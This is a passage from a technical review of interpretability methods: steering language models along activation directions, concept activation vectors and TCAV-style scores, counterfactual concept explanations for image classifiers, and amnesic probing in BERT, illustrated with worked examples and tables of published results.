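The effect of adding v at strength 1 depends on the length of the activation. It turns (2, 1) by about 8 degrees but (200, 100) by only about a tenth of a degree. Most language models rescale each activation to a standard size before the next layer uses it, so the second edit would have little effect. Panickssery and colleagues note that the length of activations generally grows exponentially with depth, so the same strength can have a large effect at an early layer and a negligible one at a late layer.

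Raj therefore reports a relative strength:

η = (length of the added vector) / (average length of activations at that layer)

If (2, 1) is typical of its layer, adding v has a relative strength of 1/2.24, or about 0.45. Relative strengths can be compared across layers and models, but the best value still has to be found by experiment.

When the step is too large, the activation loses what distinguished the input. The activations (2, 1) and (1, −2) are at right angles, and adding the concept direction v = (0.6, 0.8) to both leaves them 72 degrees apart. Adding 10v instead turns them into (8, 9) and (7, 6), which are only 8 degrees apart. Later layers then receive nearly the same direction for both inputs, made up mostly of v.

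In their toxicity experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Simai and colleagues also measured the gradual version of this decline, by adding a fixed vector at several strengths:

| Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity of text to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |

Each increase made the text less toxic, but also less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Covariance matching had a similar trade-off. At a strength that left the text about as close to the prompt as in the last row, it reduced toxicity further, to 0.018, but raised perplexity to 7.66. Comparing two steering methods at a single strength can therefore mislead, since one may look better only because its step is smaller or larger.

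Stronger steering does not always produce more of the concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths with each steering method on two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. Stronger steering always made responses follow the user's instruction less well. In the earlier layers they tested, increasing the strength made the concept more prominent in the text at first, then less prominent. In Raj's experiments, a few of the steered responses from Llama 3.1 had still not ended after 4,096 tokens. Stronger steering also tends to cause larger losses in unrelated abilities, so Raj limits those losses when choosing the strength.

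### How reliably steering works

Steering can work on average but fail on many individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 with questions from 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they measured the difference between the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour and to the opposite answer. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to these differences. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions did.

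The two-number network could not behave like this because its top is linear up to the logistic function. Adding v raises the first coordinate by 0.6 for every input, so the class always becomes more probable. Reversals require nonlinear later layers. For example, if the top multiplied the two coordinates, adding v would raise the product by 2.68 for (2, 1) but lower it by 0.92 for (−1, −1).

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to irrelevant features of the questions. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was B, and others when it was A. Balancing the letters in the training data had not prevented this. In such cases the vector may partly encode the question format instead of the behaviour.

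They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and steered with the vector from the original prompts. Steering usually still worked, though less well on average, and it was fragile for several concepts. It transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with the original and changed prompts. This is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it would not normally do.

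A year later, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues obtained similar results in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which tested Llama 2 7B on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. Steering shifted about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures count every fall in the logit difference, including those too small to change the model's choice.

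Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. All seven worked about equally well on average, but vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Many directions can apparently produce a similar average effect, so successful steering with a vector is weak evidence that it is the only direction for that behaviour.

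Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. First, steering worked better when the difference vectors from individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions. If these vectors scatter, their average describes none of them well. Second, in the most steerable datasets, readings along the steering vector fell into two tight clusters, one for each kind of answer. A follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports the same two predictors. Both take little compute to check before steering, but the evidence for them comes from one fairly old model answering multiple-choice questions.

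Raj's results show that at least the average effect is reproducible. He chose layers and strengths using one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on new questions. Across 109 settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

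Success on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free text. A language model rated the steered models' responses from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards hallucination (making up facts) slightly increased it, and so did steering away from it. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgements, but someone who had tested these vectors only on multiple-choice questions would have expected much better control.

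### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench tests whether steering changes a language model's writing better than simply asking it to write differently. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, from automatically generated descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions. The steered model answered ordinary user requests, and another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method gets no credit for mentioning the concept in gibberish. For each concept, the steering methods used the strength that had scored best on a separate set of requests.

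The table also shows how well each method detected the concept in text, in a second test. That score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
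| Linear probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored much higher than the other methods, and its score rose with model size, from about 0.71 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while the score for the difference in means stayed at about 0.24. The table also supports the earlier distinction between detecting and writing directions, because the probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did but steered less than half as well.

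*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for using many very fine-grained concepts and for sampling user requests at random instead of designing them to test each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) show in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders can come close to LoRA's score if someone uses labelled examples to choose and name their directions. Bad labels therefore caused part of the autoencoders' poor result, as Wu and colleagues had suspected.

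Heyman and Vandeputte narrowed the gap by training the steering edit to imitate prompting. They ran the model with and without an instruction, and fitted the edit so that the steered activations matched the instructed ones. Their edit has the form

h′ = h + α max(0, w · h + b) z

Here w and b determine how much to add at each token, and z is the direction to move in. As in LEACE, the vector used to measure the activation is different from the one used to change it. If the measurement at a token is below zero, nothing is added.

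On AxBench concepts from one layer of the larger Gemma model, this edit scored 1.120 when applied at all layers, compared with 1.075 for prompting and 0.322 for the difference in means. On the smaller model, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting, but the edited model's answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

Varying the strength by token accounts for only part of this improvement. In the larger model, a constant vector trained the same way scored 0.903 when added at a single layer, and constant vectors at all layers scored 1.053. Much of the weakness of ordinary steering in that model therefore came from how researchers found the vector rather than from adding it.

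Prompting still worked better than editing on some tasks. The best of these edits raised the larger Gemma model's compliance with formatting instructions from 11% to 72%, while including the instruction in the prompt raised it to 86%. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction can't specify. Combining a prompt with a single-layer edit raised compliance to 93%. Panickssery and colleagues had also found that steering usually added to the effect of a system prompt.

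### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues steered a model's personality with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Heyman and Vandeputte, who reused the method, describe an automated pipeline that needs no multiple-choice answers. For each trait, it generates 20 training questions, five instructions that elicit the trait, and five that elicit its opposite. Pairing each question with each instruction gives 100 prompts of each kind, and the model writes ten responses to each prompt. A language model then judges the responses, and the pipeline discards those that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the remaining responses in the two groups.

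These vectors shift a model's character, but in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests they also made the text much less coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as text from a prompted model, then compared how strongly each showed the trait. The table gives averages over the three traits, out of 100.

| Model | Persona vector | Trained edit at all layers | Prompting |
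|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

With a lower coherence requirement, the original vectors reached 46 to 75. A persona vector can therefore make a trait obvious to a researcher studying it, but it can still be a poor substitute for an instruction when the quality of the text matters.

### Chest x-rays that show more or less of a disease

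With images, moving along a direction can produce a picture of the change. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) did this with chest x-rays in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*. They used an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on x-rays without any disease labels. To find a direction for an enlarged heart, they trained a CAV on the codes of 250 x-rays with that label and 250 without it. They then encoded a patient's x-ray, added or subtracted the vector, and decoded the result. In their example, adding the vector enlarges the heart and subtracting it shrinks the heart, while the picture remains recognisably the same chest.

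To test whether the changes appeared in the right place, they compared the changed pixels with boxes marking the disease. They measured intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The baseline, Latent Shift, uses the same kind of autoencoder but follows the gradient of a disease classifier instead of a CAV. The CAVs in the table are averages of several vectors from one of the study's two x-ray collections.

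| Finding | Averaged CAV | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule (a small spot) | 0.0004 | 0.0088 |

The CAV beat the baseline for enlarged hearts but scored below it in every other case. It beat the baseline only when averaged, as the individual CAVs scored only 0.26. The direction also depended on the data, and even the average of the vectors from the second collection scored only 0.22.

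For small findings, moving along the vector often produced no meaningful change in the picture. Maksudov and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the autoencoder rebuilds fine detail poorly, so a nodule may vanish from the picture before the edit. Second, a nodule can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, so a single vector fitted to many patients combines all those places instead of drawing a nodule in one of them. One direction can represent an enlarged heart because the heart is in roughly the same place in every x-ray.

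## Scoring how an edit changes the output

After editing an activation, a researcher can compare the network's new output with the original and express the difference as a numerical score. The researcher can then use these scores to rank concepts by their effect on a prediction. Scoring methods differ in how far they move the activation, and they can give very different scores for the same concept and input.

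### Derivatives and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues define conceptual sensitivity to measure the effect of an infinitesimal edit. It is the rate at which a class's logit (its raw score) changes as the activation starts to move along the unit CAV v. The sensitivity equals v · g, where g is the gradient of the logit (its rate of change with respect to each coordinate of the activation).

In the two-number network, the logit is the first coordinate minus 1, so g = (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 0.6. The derivative of the probability p is the derivative of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). For h = (2, 1), this gives 0.6 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.118. For an input where p = 0.99, the probability's derivative is only 0.006, although the logit's derivative is still 0.6.

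Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class with the TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors"), which is the share of the class's inputs that have a positive sensitivity. A score of 1 for stripes and zebras means that a tiny step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for every zebra photograph. The score does not depend on the size of the effect. In the two-number network, every input has a sensitivity of 0.6 along v, so v scores 1. The direction (0.01, 1) also scores 1, although its effect is a sixtieth as large.

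*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes the score unstable for concepts with little influence. Suppose a concept's true direction is (0, 1), which has no effect on the class. Sampling noise will tilt the estimated CAV slightly, perhaps to (0.01, 1) or (−0.01, 1). The TCAV score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. More examples make the tilt smaller, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

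The usual remedy is to split the examples into batches, train a CAV on each, and average the TCAV scores, but this makes each CAV noisier. Schnoor and colleagues instead train one CAV on all the examples and replace each 1 or 0 in the score with Φ(cS). Here S is the sensitivity, c sets the steepness, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With c = 1, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.504 and 0.496 instead of 1 and 0. Assuming normally distributed estimates, they derive a value of c that gives the same average score as the usual remedy with no more variance. A different value of c makes Φ(cS) the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

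A smoother count does not correct for a poor direction. In the earlier example, the SVM's direction, (0, 1), has a sensitivity of exactly zero, which does not count as positive. Its TCAV score is therefore 0, whereas v scores 1. Pahde and colleagues found a similar error in VGG16 on their cartoon birds, where the SVM's direction for a wing gave a negative overall sensitivity and the difference in means correctly gave a positive one.

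TCAV can also indicate that a concept influences the output when it doesn't. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. Colour nevertheless had a statistically significant TCAV score at two of the three layers. For irrelevant concepts, the score tended to jump between 0 and 1 from one CAV to the next, when it should have stayed near 0.5.

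### Scores that take a full step

A derivative describes the network only at the starting point. As Schrouff and colleagues note, a high derivative could precede a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or one from 0.9 to 0.92. Taking the step settles which. Abid and Zou did this in 2021 with the conceptual explanation score (CES), in the first version of the paper on model mistakes that they later extended with Yuksekgonul. The score is the change in the correct class's probability after adding δ times the CAV:

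CES = t(b(x) + δv) − t(b(x))

They set δ to 10,000.

Schwalbe renames this the counterfactual explanation score. One passage of the review gives the formula above and presents it as an approximation of the derivative. Another passage, just after explaining removal by orthogonal projection, describes the score as the difference between adding the concept and removing it. These two quantities are different, and the table gives both for h = (2, 1) and a step of 1. It also gives the original probability minus the probability after removal, which other methods use.

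| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the probability | 0.6 × 0.731 × 0.269 | 0.118 |
| Added minus original | 0.832 − 0.731 | 0.101 |
| Original minus removed | 0.731 − 0.450 | 0.281 |
| Added minus removed | 0.832 − 0.450 | 0.382 |

Removal changes the output more than addition mostly because it moves the activation 2 units instead of 1. The change per unit is also larger for removal (0.140) than for addition (0.101), because of the shape of the logistic function, which is steepest at a probability of 0.5.

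The scores also measure different effects. Original minus removed measures how much the concept contributed to this prediction, so it is zero for any activation with a reading of zero, even if the network responds strongly to the concept. Added minus original measures what more of the concept would do, which is more useful if the network made a mistake because something was missing from the image. Added minus removed is the sum of the other two, so a large value could come from either.

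Schwalbe's description of CES as an approximate derivative holds only for short steps. Dividing the change for a step of 0.01 by 0.01 gives 0.118, and the change for a step of 1 is still fairly close to that. The change for a step of 10,000 is a poor approximation of the derivative.

### Saturation

Adding 10,000v to h = (2, 1) raises the first coordinate to 6,002. The probability is then 1 to within rounding error, and the score is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. The direction (0.01, 1) raises the first coordinate by only 100, but this also brings the probability to 1 within rounding error, so the score is again 0.269. Practically every direction scores 0.269 if it favours the class and −0.731 if it opposes it. Because the score has saturated, it can separate helpful concepts from harmful ones but can't rank them by strength.

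With more than two classes, even the sign of the score can be misleading. If the top of the network is linear up to the final conversion into probabilities, a step along v changes each class's logit at a constant rate. After a long enough step, the class whose logit rises fastest has nearly all the probability. A concept that raises the correct class's logit a lot, but another class's slightly more, then gets the same score as a concept that lowers the correct class's logit.

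Nonlinear layers do not generally prevent saturation. Many image classifiers use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far enough along any direction, each of these units stays either on or off, so the logits again change at constant rates, which depend on v and not on h. A score meant to explain one prediction then reflects little about the input beyond its starting probability.

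Abid and Zou nevertheless reported that their results were not very sensitive to the step size. The scores could still have been saturated, because a saturated score stays the same when the step doubles. But their steps may have moved the activations by less than 10,000. They do not say that they scaled the CAVs to length 1, and the weight vector of an SVM can be very short when activations are large. If its length were 0.0001, a step size of 10,000 would move the activation by only 1.

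Their experiments suggest that the scores had not fully saturated. They built a library of 156 concepts and trained seven classifiers on pictures in which one class always appeared with the same irrelevant concept. They then scored the concepts on 50 pictures per classifier that showed the class without that concept. For most of the classifiers, the missing concept ranked in the top three in over 90% of the pictures. For two, it did so in less than 60%, though scoring pictures in batches of five brought the rate above 80%. If dozens of concepts had tied for the highest score, the missing one would rarely have ranked in the top three.

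Abid and Zou also ran a test with Granny Smith apples, which were always green in the data used to train SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. As they faded a photograph of an apple to grey, the probability of the correct label fell and the score for greenness rose. They repeated this with 25 photographs. The greenness score should rise as the apple loses its color, but a lower starting probability also gives any helpful concept more room to raise it. In the two-number network, every helpful concept has the same saturated score, 1 minus the original probability. The test is therefore informative only to the extent that the score for greenness rose relative to the scores for other concepts. Abid and Zou rescaled their scores to lie between −1 and 1, which may partly correct for the effect of the starting probability.

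### Shorter steps and a stricter test

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, use the same difference in probabilities but scale the CAV to length 1 and take a step of 10. They call the method robust concept activation vectors (RCAV).

To test RCAV, researchers needed to know how sensitive a network really was to a concept. They took microscope images of lymph nodes and increased the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that a network trained on these images could learn to use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. Given pairs of test images, RCAV correctly identified the one more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV's derivative, which is no better than guessing. That comparison used the layer where TCAV did worst. At three deeper layers, RCAV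 got 83–91% of pairs right and TCAV got 68–70%. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, RCAV got 64% right and TCAV got 53%.

Pfau and colleagues blame TCAV's poor results on its straight-line approximation of the network. Their own comparison of step sizes points to another possible cause:

| Step size | Average score | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
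| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

Up to a step of 10, the average score grows in proportion to the step, as expected if a linear approximation is good. Yet RCAV ordered most pairs correctly even with a step of 0.1. This may be because RCAV and the contrast test both measure probabilities, while TCAV measures logits. The derivative of a logit lacks the factor p(1 − p) that makes the probabilities of confident predictions change less. *CEBaB* (2022), which compares explanations of text classifiers with the measured effects of concepts, has the same mismatch and passes TCAV's derivative through tanh. This keeps the values between −1 and 1 but does not restore the missing factor.

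The table also shows that a ranking can be insensitive to step size because very long steps have saturated the scores, which then stop changing. A stable ranking is reassuring only when the steps are short enough that doubling them roughly doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. Pfau and colleagues advise choosing a step that gives scores between 0.001 and 0.1, which is usually far from saturation. The same check would be sensible for CES.

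RCAV still scores a whole class by counting signs. It takes the share of inputs whose class probability does not fall after the edit and subtracts 0.5. Pfau and colleagues point out that if the layers above the edit are linear, this score is always 0.5 or −0.5, because a fixed step then has the same effect on every input.

RCAV's larger contribution is its significance test, which shuffles the concept labels many times, trains a CAV on each shuffled set, and checks how often these meaningless directions score as high as the real one. In experiments with concepts that should not matter, such as colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks, TCAV's usual t-test declared the irrelevant concepts significant every time after correction for multiple tests, and RCAV's test never did. Most of this improvement came from the test, not the score. In the shark experiment, before correction,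 replacing the t-test with the shuffled-label test reduced the false positive rate from 93% to 13% for RCAV's score and from 100% to 60% for TCAV's.

*Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) applied RCAV to 16 concepts found without labels in a deepfake detector. A concept located around the mouth pushed the detector towards "fake", one on the nose pushed it towards "real", and four had almost no effect. Adding or removing concepts corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes, which is fairly easy with two classes and 16 adjustable amounts. A harder test gave one image's activation the concept amounts of another image. The prediction then matched the second image's prediction 87% of the time.

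### Adding up derivatives along a path

Schrouff and colleagues propose integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which adds up the derivatives along a path from a baseline activation to the actual one. If the baseline is the activation with some of the concept subtracted, the path runs along v, and the total equals the original output minus the output after removal. In the example, the derivative of the probability is 0.149 after removal, rises to 0.150, then falls to 0.118 at h. Its average over the path is 0.140, and the path is 2 units long, so the total is 0.281, as in the earlier table.

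Other baselines give other answers. One option is to move the activation along v to the concept classifier's decision boundary instead of to a reading of zero. Another is to start from an activation for which the network is undecided, with a probability of 0.5. With two classes and a linear top, the score is then

(cosine of the angle between v and the class's weight vector)² × (p − 0.5)

For h = (2, 1), this is 0.36 × 0.231 = 0.083, less than a third of 0.281. Because the formula squares the cosine, reversing v does not change the score, so the score measures how much of the prediction lies along the concept's axis but not whether adding the concept would raise the class's output.

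In the experiment with coloured bars, ICS was close to zero for colour and about 0.5 or −0.5 for orientation, depending on which way the bar lay. For an ImageNet classifier's "basketball" class, the TCAV scores were 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race, but the ICS scores for both were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the classifier is unbiased. ICS also depends on the quality of the CAVs. When the researchers cut the number of concept examples from 30 per coordinate of the activation to one for every ten coordinates, the gap between ICS scores for relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45% to 15%.

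They also tested whether the scores help people predict a classifier's output. Seventy-eight machine learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether the classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People with no explanation were right 69% of the time, and people who saw scores for the class as a whole were right 65% of the time. Adding ICS scores for each picture raised accuracy to 82%. But on the 11 pictures the classifier got wrong, which would matter most to someone debugging it, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

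### Realistic changes that correct a mistake

In the 2022 version of their paper, Abid and colleagues replaced CES with conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE). CCE looks for a few concept changes, each of a realistic size, that together would correct a mistake. The edited activation is

h′ = h + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

where each cᵢ is a concept vector and aᵢ is the amount to add. CCE chooses the amounts to minimise

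−log(probability of the correct class) + 0.1 × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + 0.01 × (length of the list of amounts)

The first term falls as the correct class becomes more probable, but flattens out as the probability approaches 1, so very large steps bring little benefit. The second term keeps the explanation short. Roughly, the amount of a concept stays at exactly zero unless adding that concept lowers the first term by more than 0.1 per unit. The third term discourages large changes overall.

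Abid and colleagues keep edits realistic by limiting how far an activation can end up from the boundary of the concept's SVM. The limit is the largest distance among the examples used to learn the concept, and they scale cᵢ so that adding it once moves an activation by that distance. Suppose the largest distance is 4 and the current picture is at distance 1 on the side without the concept. CCE can then add at most (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 times cᵢ, which moves the picture to distance 4 on the other side. A similar limit applies to removal. CCE also cannot add a concept that the SVM already detects, or remove one that it does not.

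These limits matter because Abid and colleagues edit the layer just before ResNet18's final linear classifier, where the saturation argument applies exactly. But the limits do not correct the direction of the edit, since CCE still moves activations along the direction the SVM uses to detect the concept.

Abid and colleagues trained classifiers in 20 scenarios, each with five kinds of animal and one misleading association. In one scenario, every training picture of a dog contained snow. That classifier recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs elsewhere. For each scenario, they took 50 misclassified pictures without the misleading concept and checked whether that concept ranked among the top three of about 168 concepts.

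| Method | Right concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% |
| Derivative along the CAV | 0.3% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| One concept at a time, with a realistic step | 91% |
| CCE | 95% |

For a classifier trained without the misleading association, CCE ranked the concept in the top three only 4% of the time, so its rankings did not simply reflect which concepts match the pictures.

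The method in the second-last row is essentially CES with the step set to the largest amount of the concept seen in the examples, and it does almost as well as CCE. About four fifths of CCE's advantage comes from one scenario, dogs with chairs, where CCE found the concept 98% of the time and the simpler method found it 36% of the time. A sensible step size therefore seems to matter much more than optimising all the concepts together. The derivative did worse than chance. Abid and colleagues say it was not designed to explain single inputs. It also ignores how widely activations vary along each concept.

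The limits on adding concepts help when a class has more than one misleading association. Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on dogs photographed either with water or with a bed. The one-at-a-time method attributed mistakes to the absence of both, even for a misclassified dog that was already next to water. CCE lowered the score for water in that picture.

CCE also worked with weaker associations, finding the misleading concept in most scenarios when only about 20% of the class's training pictures contained it. But it can only return concepts from its library. When Abid and colleagues deleted "bed" from the library, the top concepts for dogs with beds were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which would still help a user identify the problem. When they deleted "snow", the top concepts were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight, which are much less helpful.

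### Two medical cases

Abid and colleagues then applied CCE to medical classifiers whose flaws they had not planted. The first distinguishes 114 skin conditions and is right only 20% of the time. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 pictures of the lightest skin types but only 24 of the darkest. For 23 of 24 misclassified pictures of this condition on dark skin, CCE ranked dark skin among the three concepts most worth removing. For other pictures, its explanations were blur, a lack of zoom or too much hair, which a dermatologist judged plausible. It sometimes also returned "water" or "ashcan", probably because those directions resemble some skin texture that the concept library lacks.

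The second classifier detects collapsed lungs in chest x-rays. It was trained only on frontal views, and Abid and colleagues tested it on x-rays from another hospital. They selected 150 misclassified side views, and CCE gave "side view" the most negative score in all 150. This result is less impressive because few other concepts could have received a negative score. CCE can give one only to concepts it detects in the picture, and the new medical concepts covered only the view, two other conditions, sex and age. A cardiologist agreed that a model trained without side views might fail on them, but a comparison with misclassified frontal views would have been a stronger test.

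### Concepts defined by text

CCE needs example pictures for every concept, and its explanations can change with the examples. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues drew two random sets of 30 pictures for each of CCE's concepts. The two CAVs for stripes had a cosine similarity of only 0.73, and CCE's rankings of concepts from the two sets had little in common. The examples for one concept can also contain another. Most pictures of grass are green, and when the researchers used CCE to find how to turn a Granny Smith apple into a strawberry, it suggested removing grass from a picture that contained none.

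CounTEX defines concepts with words instead. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The direction for stripes is CLIP's vector for "a photo of striped object" minus its vector for "a photo of object". A small network maps the classifier's activation into CLIP's space, CounTEX adds a weighted combination of concept directions there, and a second small network maps the result back. As in CCE, optimisation chooses the weights, with penalties that keep the explanation short and the edit small.

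Kim, Oh and colleagues compared the methods using two datasets that list the attributes of each class of animal. An explanation of how to turn a zebra into a polar bear, for example, should rank the attributes that only polar bears have above those that only zebras have. CounTEX's AUROC was 0.73–0.81, depending on the classifier and dataset, and CCE's was 0.58–0.71. However, the test measures agreement with people's descriptions of animals, so a faithful explanation could score badly if the classifier recognised polar bears by the ice around them.

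Translation also adds error. For ResNet18, the network that translates back from CLIP's space has a squared error of about a third of the activation's squared length. This is less than half the typical squared difference between two pictures of the same class, but it can affect a prediction even when no concept has changed. On one dataset, CounTEX did best with a classifier built directly on CLIP, which needs no translation, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.73 for both ResNets.

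CounTEX's most persuasive example is a hippopotamus that a classifier mistook for a rhinoceros. According to its explanation, adding water and removing field would correct the prediction. Kim, Oh and colleagues used an image editor to replace the background with water, and the classifier then gave the right answer. The explanation also fits the training pictures, where most of the rhinoceroses stood in fields and many of the hippopotamuses were in water. Changing the picture itself is a much better check than editing the activations again, although this was only one picture.

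### Why one class and not another

A score for a single class can miss how an edit affects that class relative to a close alternative. Suppose we add a second class to the two-number network, with the second coordinate as its logit. For h = (2, 1), both logits are 1, so each class has probability 0.5. Adding v raises the first class's logit by 0.6, so TCAV would count the concept as evidence for that class. But adding v also raises the second class's logit by 0.8, so the first class's probability falls to 0.45.

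Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, score the difference between the two logits instead. They find concepts without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation, and write each activation as a sum of concept directions. Each concept's score is its contribution to the difference as all the concept amounts grow from zero to their actual values. When only a linear layer follows, a concept's contribution to each logit is a simple product. For h = 1.25v + 1.25u, the first concept contributes 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 to the first class's logit and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 to the rival's, so its score is −0.25. The second concept contributes 1.25 to the first class and nothing to the rival, so its score is 1.25. The paper reports both contributions as well as their difference, to show whether a concept supports both classes or mainly one.

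Beagles and English foxhounds, which ResNet50 often confuses, illustrate this. One concept extracted from the beagle pictures favoured foxhounds. Another was important for recognising beagles in general but did little to distinguish them from foxhounds. Many of the strongest concepts raised both logits, as one would expect of features most hounds share. When beagles were compared with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with them less often, more concepts clearly favoured beagles.

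To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts by orthogonal projection and measured the change in the difference between the logits. Across 202 pairs of classes, this moved the difference further in the predicted direction, on average, than removing random concepts did. Their ranking also did better than one based on importance to a single class, especially for concepts that favoured the rival class. They advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the sum of concept directions only approximates the original activation. Because each class has its own set of ten concepts, the scores for beagles cannot be compared directly with those for another breed.

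## Whether an edit reveals the model's own use of a concept

If removing gender from a network's activations changes its predictions, it is natural to conclude that the network was using gender. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The edit removes the concept in every form that the later layers could use.
2. The edit removes nothing else.
3. The later layers process the edited activation as they would process an ordinary one.

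If an edit removes the concept completely, leaves other information intact, and keeps the activations natural, then the change in output is the effect of having the concept at that layer, and no change means later layers do not use it. In practice, all three conditions can fail. Incomplete removal tends to hide the network's use of a concept, while collateral damage and unnatural activations tend to make an unused concept look important.

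### When the concept survives the edit

In the earlier example of the limits of linear erasure, the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) without the concept, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with it. If the top of the network multiplies the two coordinates and applies the logistic function, the output is 0.73 without the concept and 0.27 with it, so it depends only on the concept. Because LEACE leaves these activations unchanged, the output doesn't change either, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept.

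Something similar happens in BERT, where later layers can apparently rebuild much of what an edit to an early layer removes, presumably from nonlinear traces. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from one layer at a time, then trained new probes on the layers above. The new probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after an edit to any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after an edit higher up. The paper's main experiments edited the last layer, where rebuilding is less of a problem because only a linear step turns activations into word scores.

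### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's activations and measures how much worse the model gets at its task. Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT, which predicts words. In their first set of experiments, the words were visible in the input, and the unedited model reproduced 94% of them. They removed six grammatical properties, one at a time. Because almost any large edit does some damage, they compared each removal with a control that removed the same number of directions, chosen at random.

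| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
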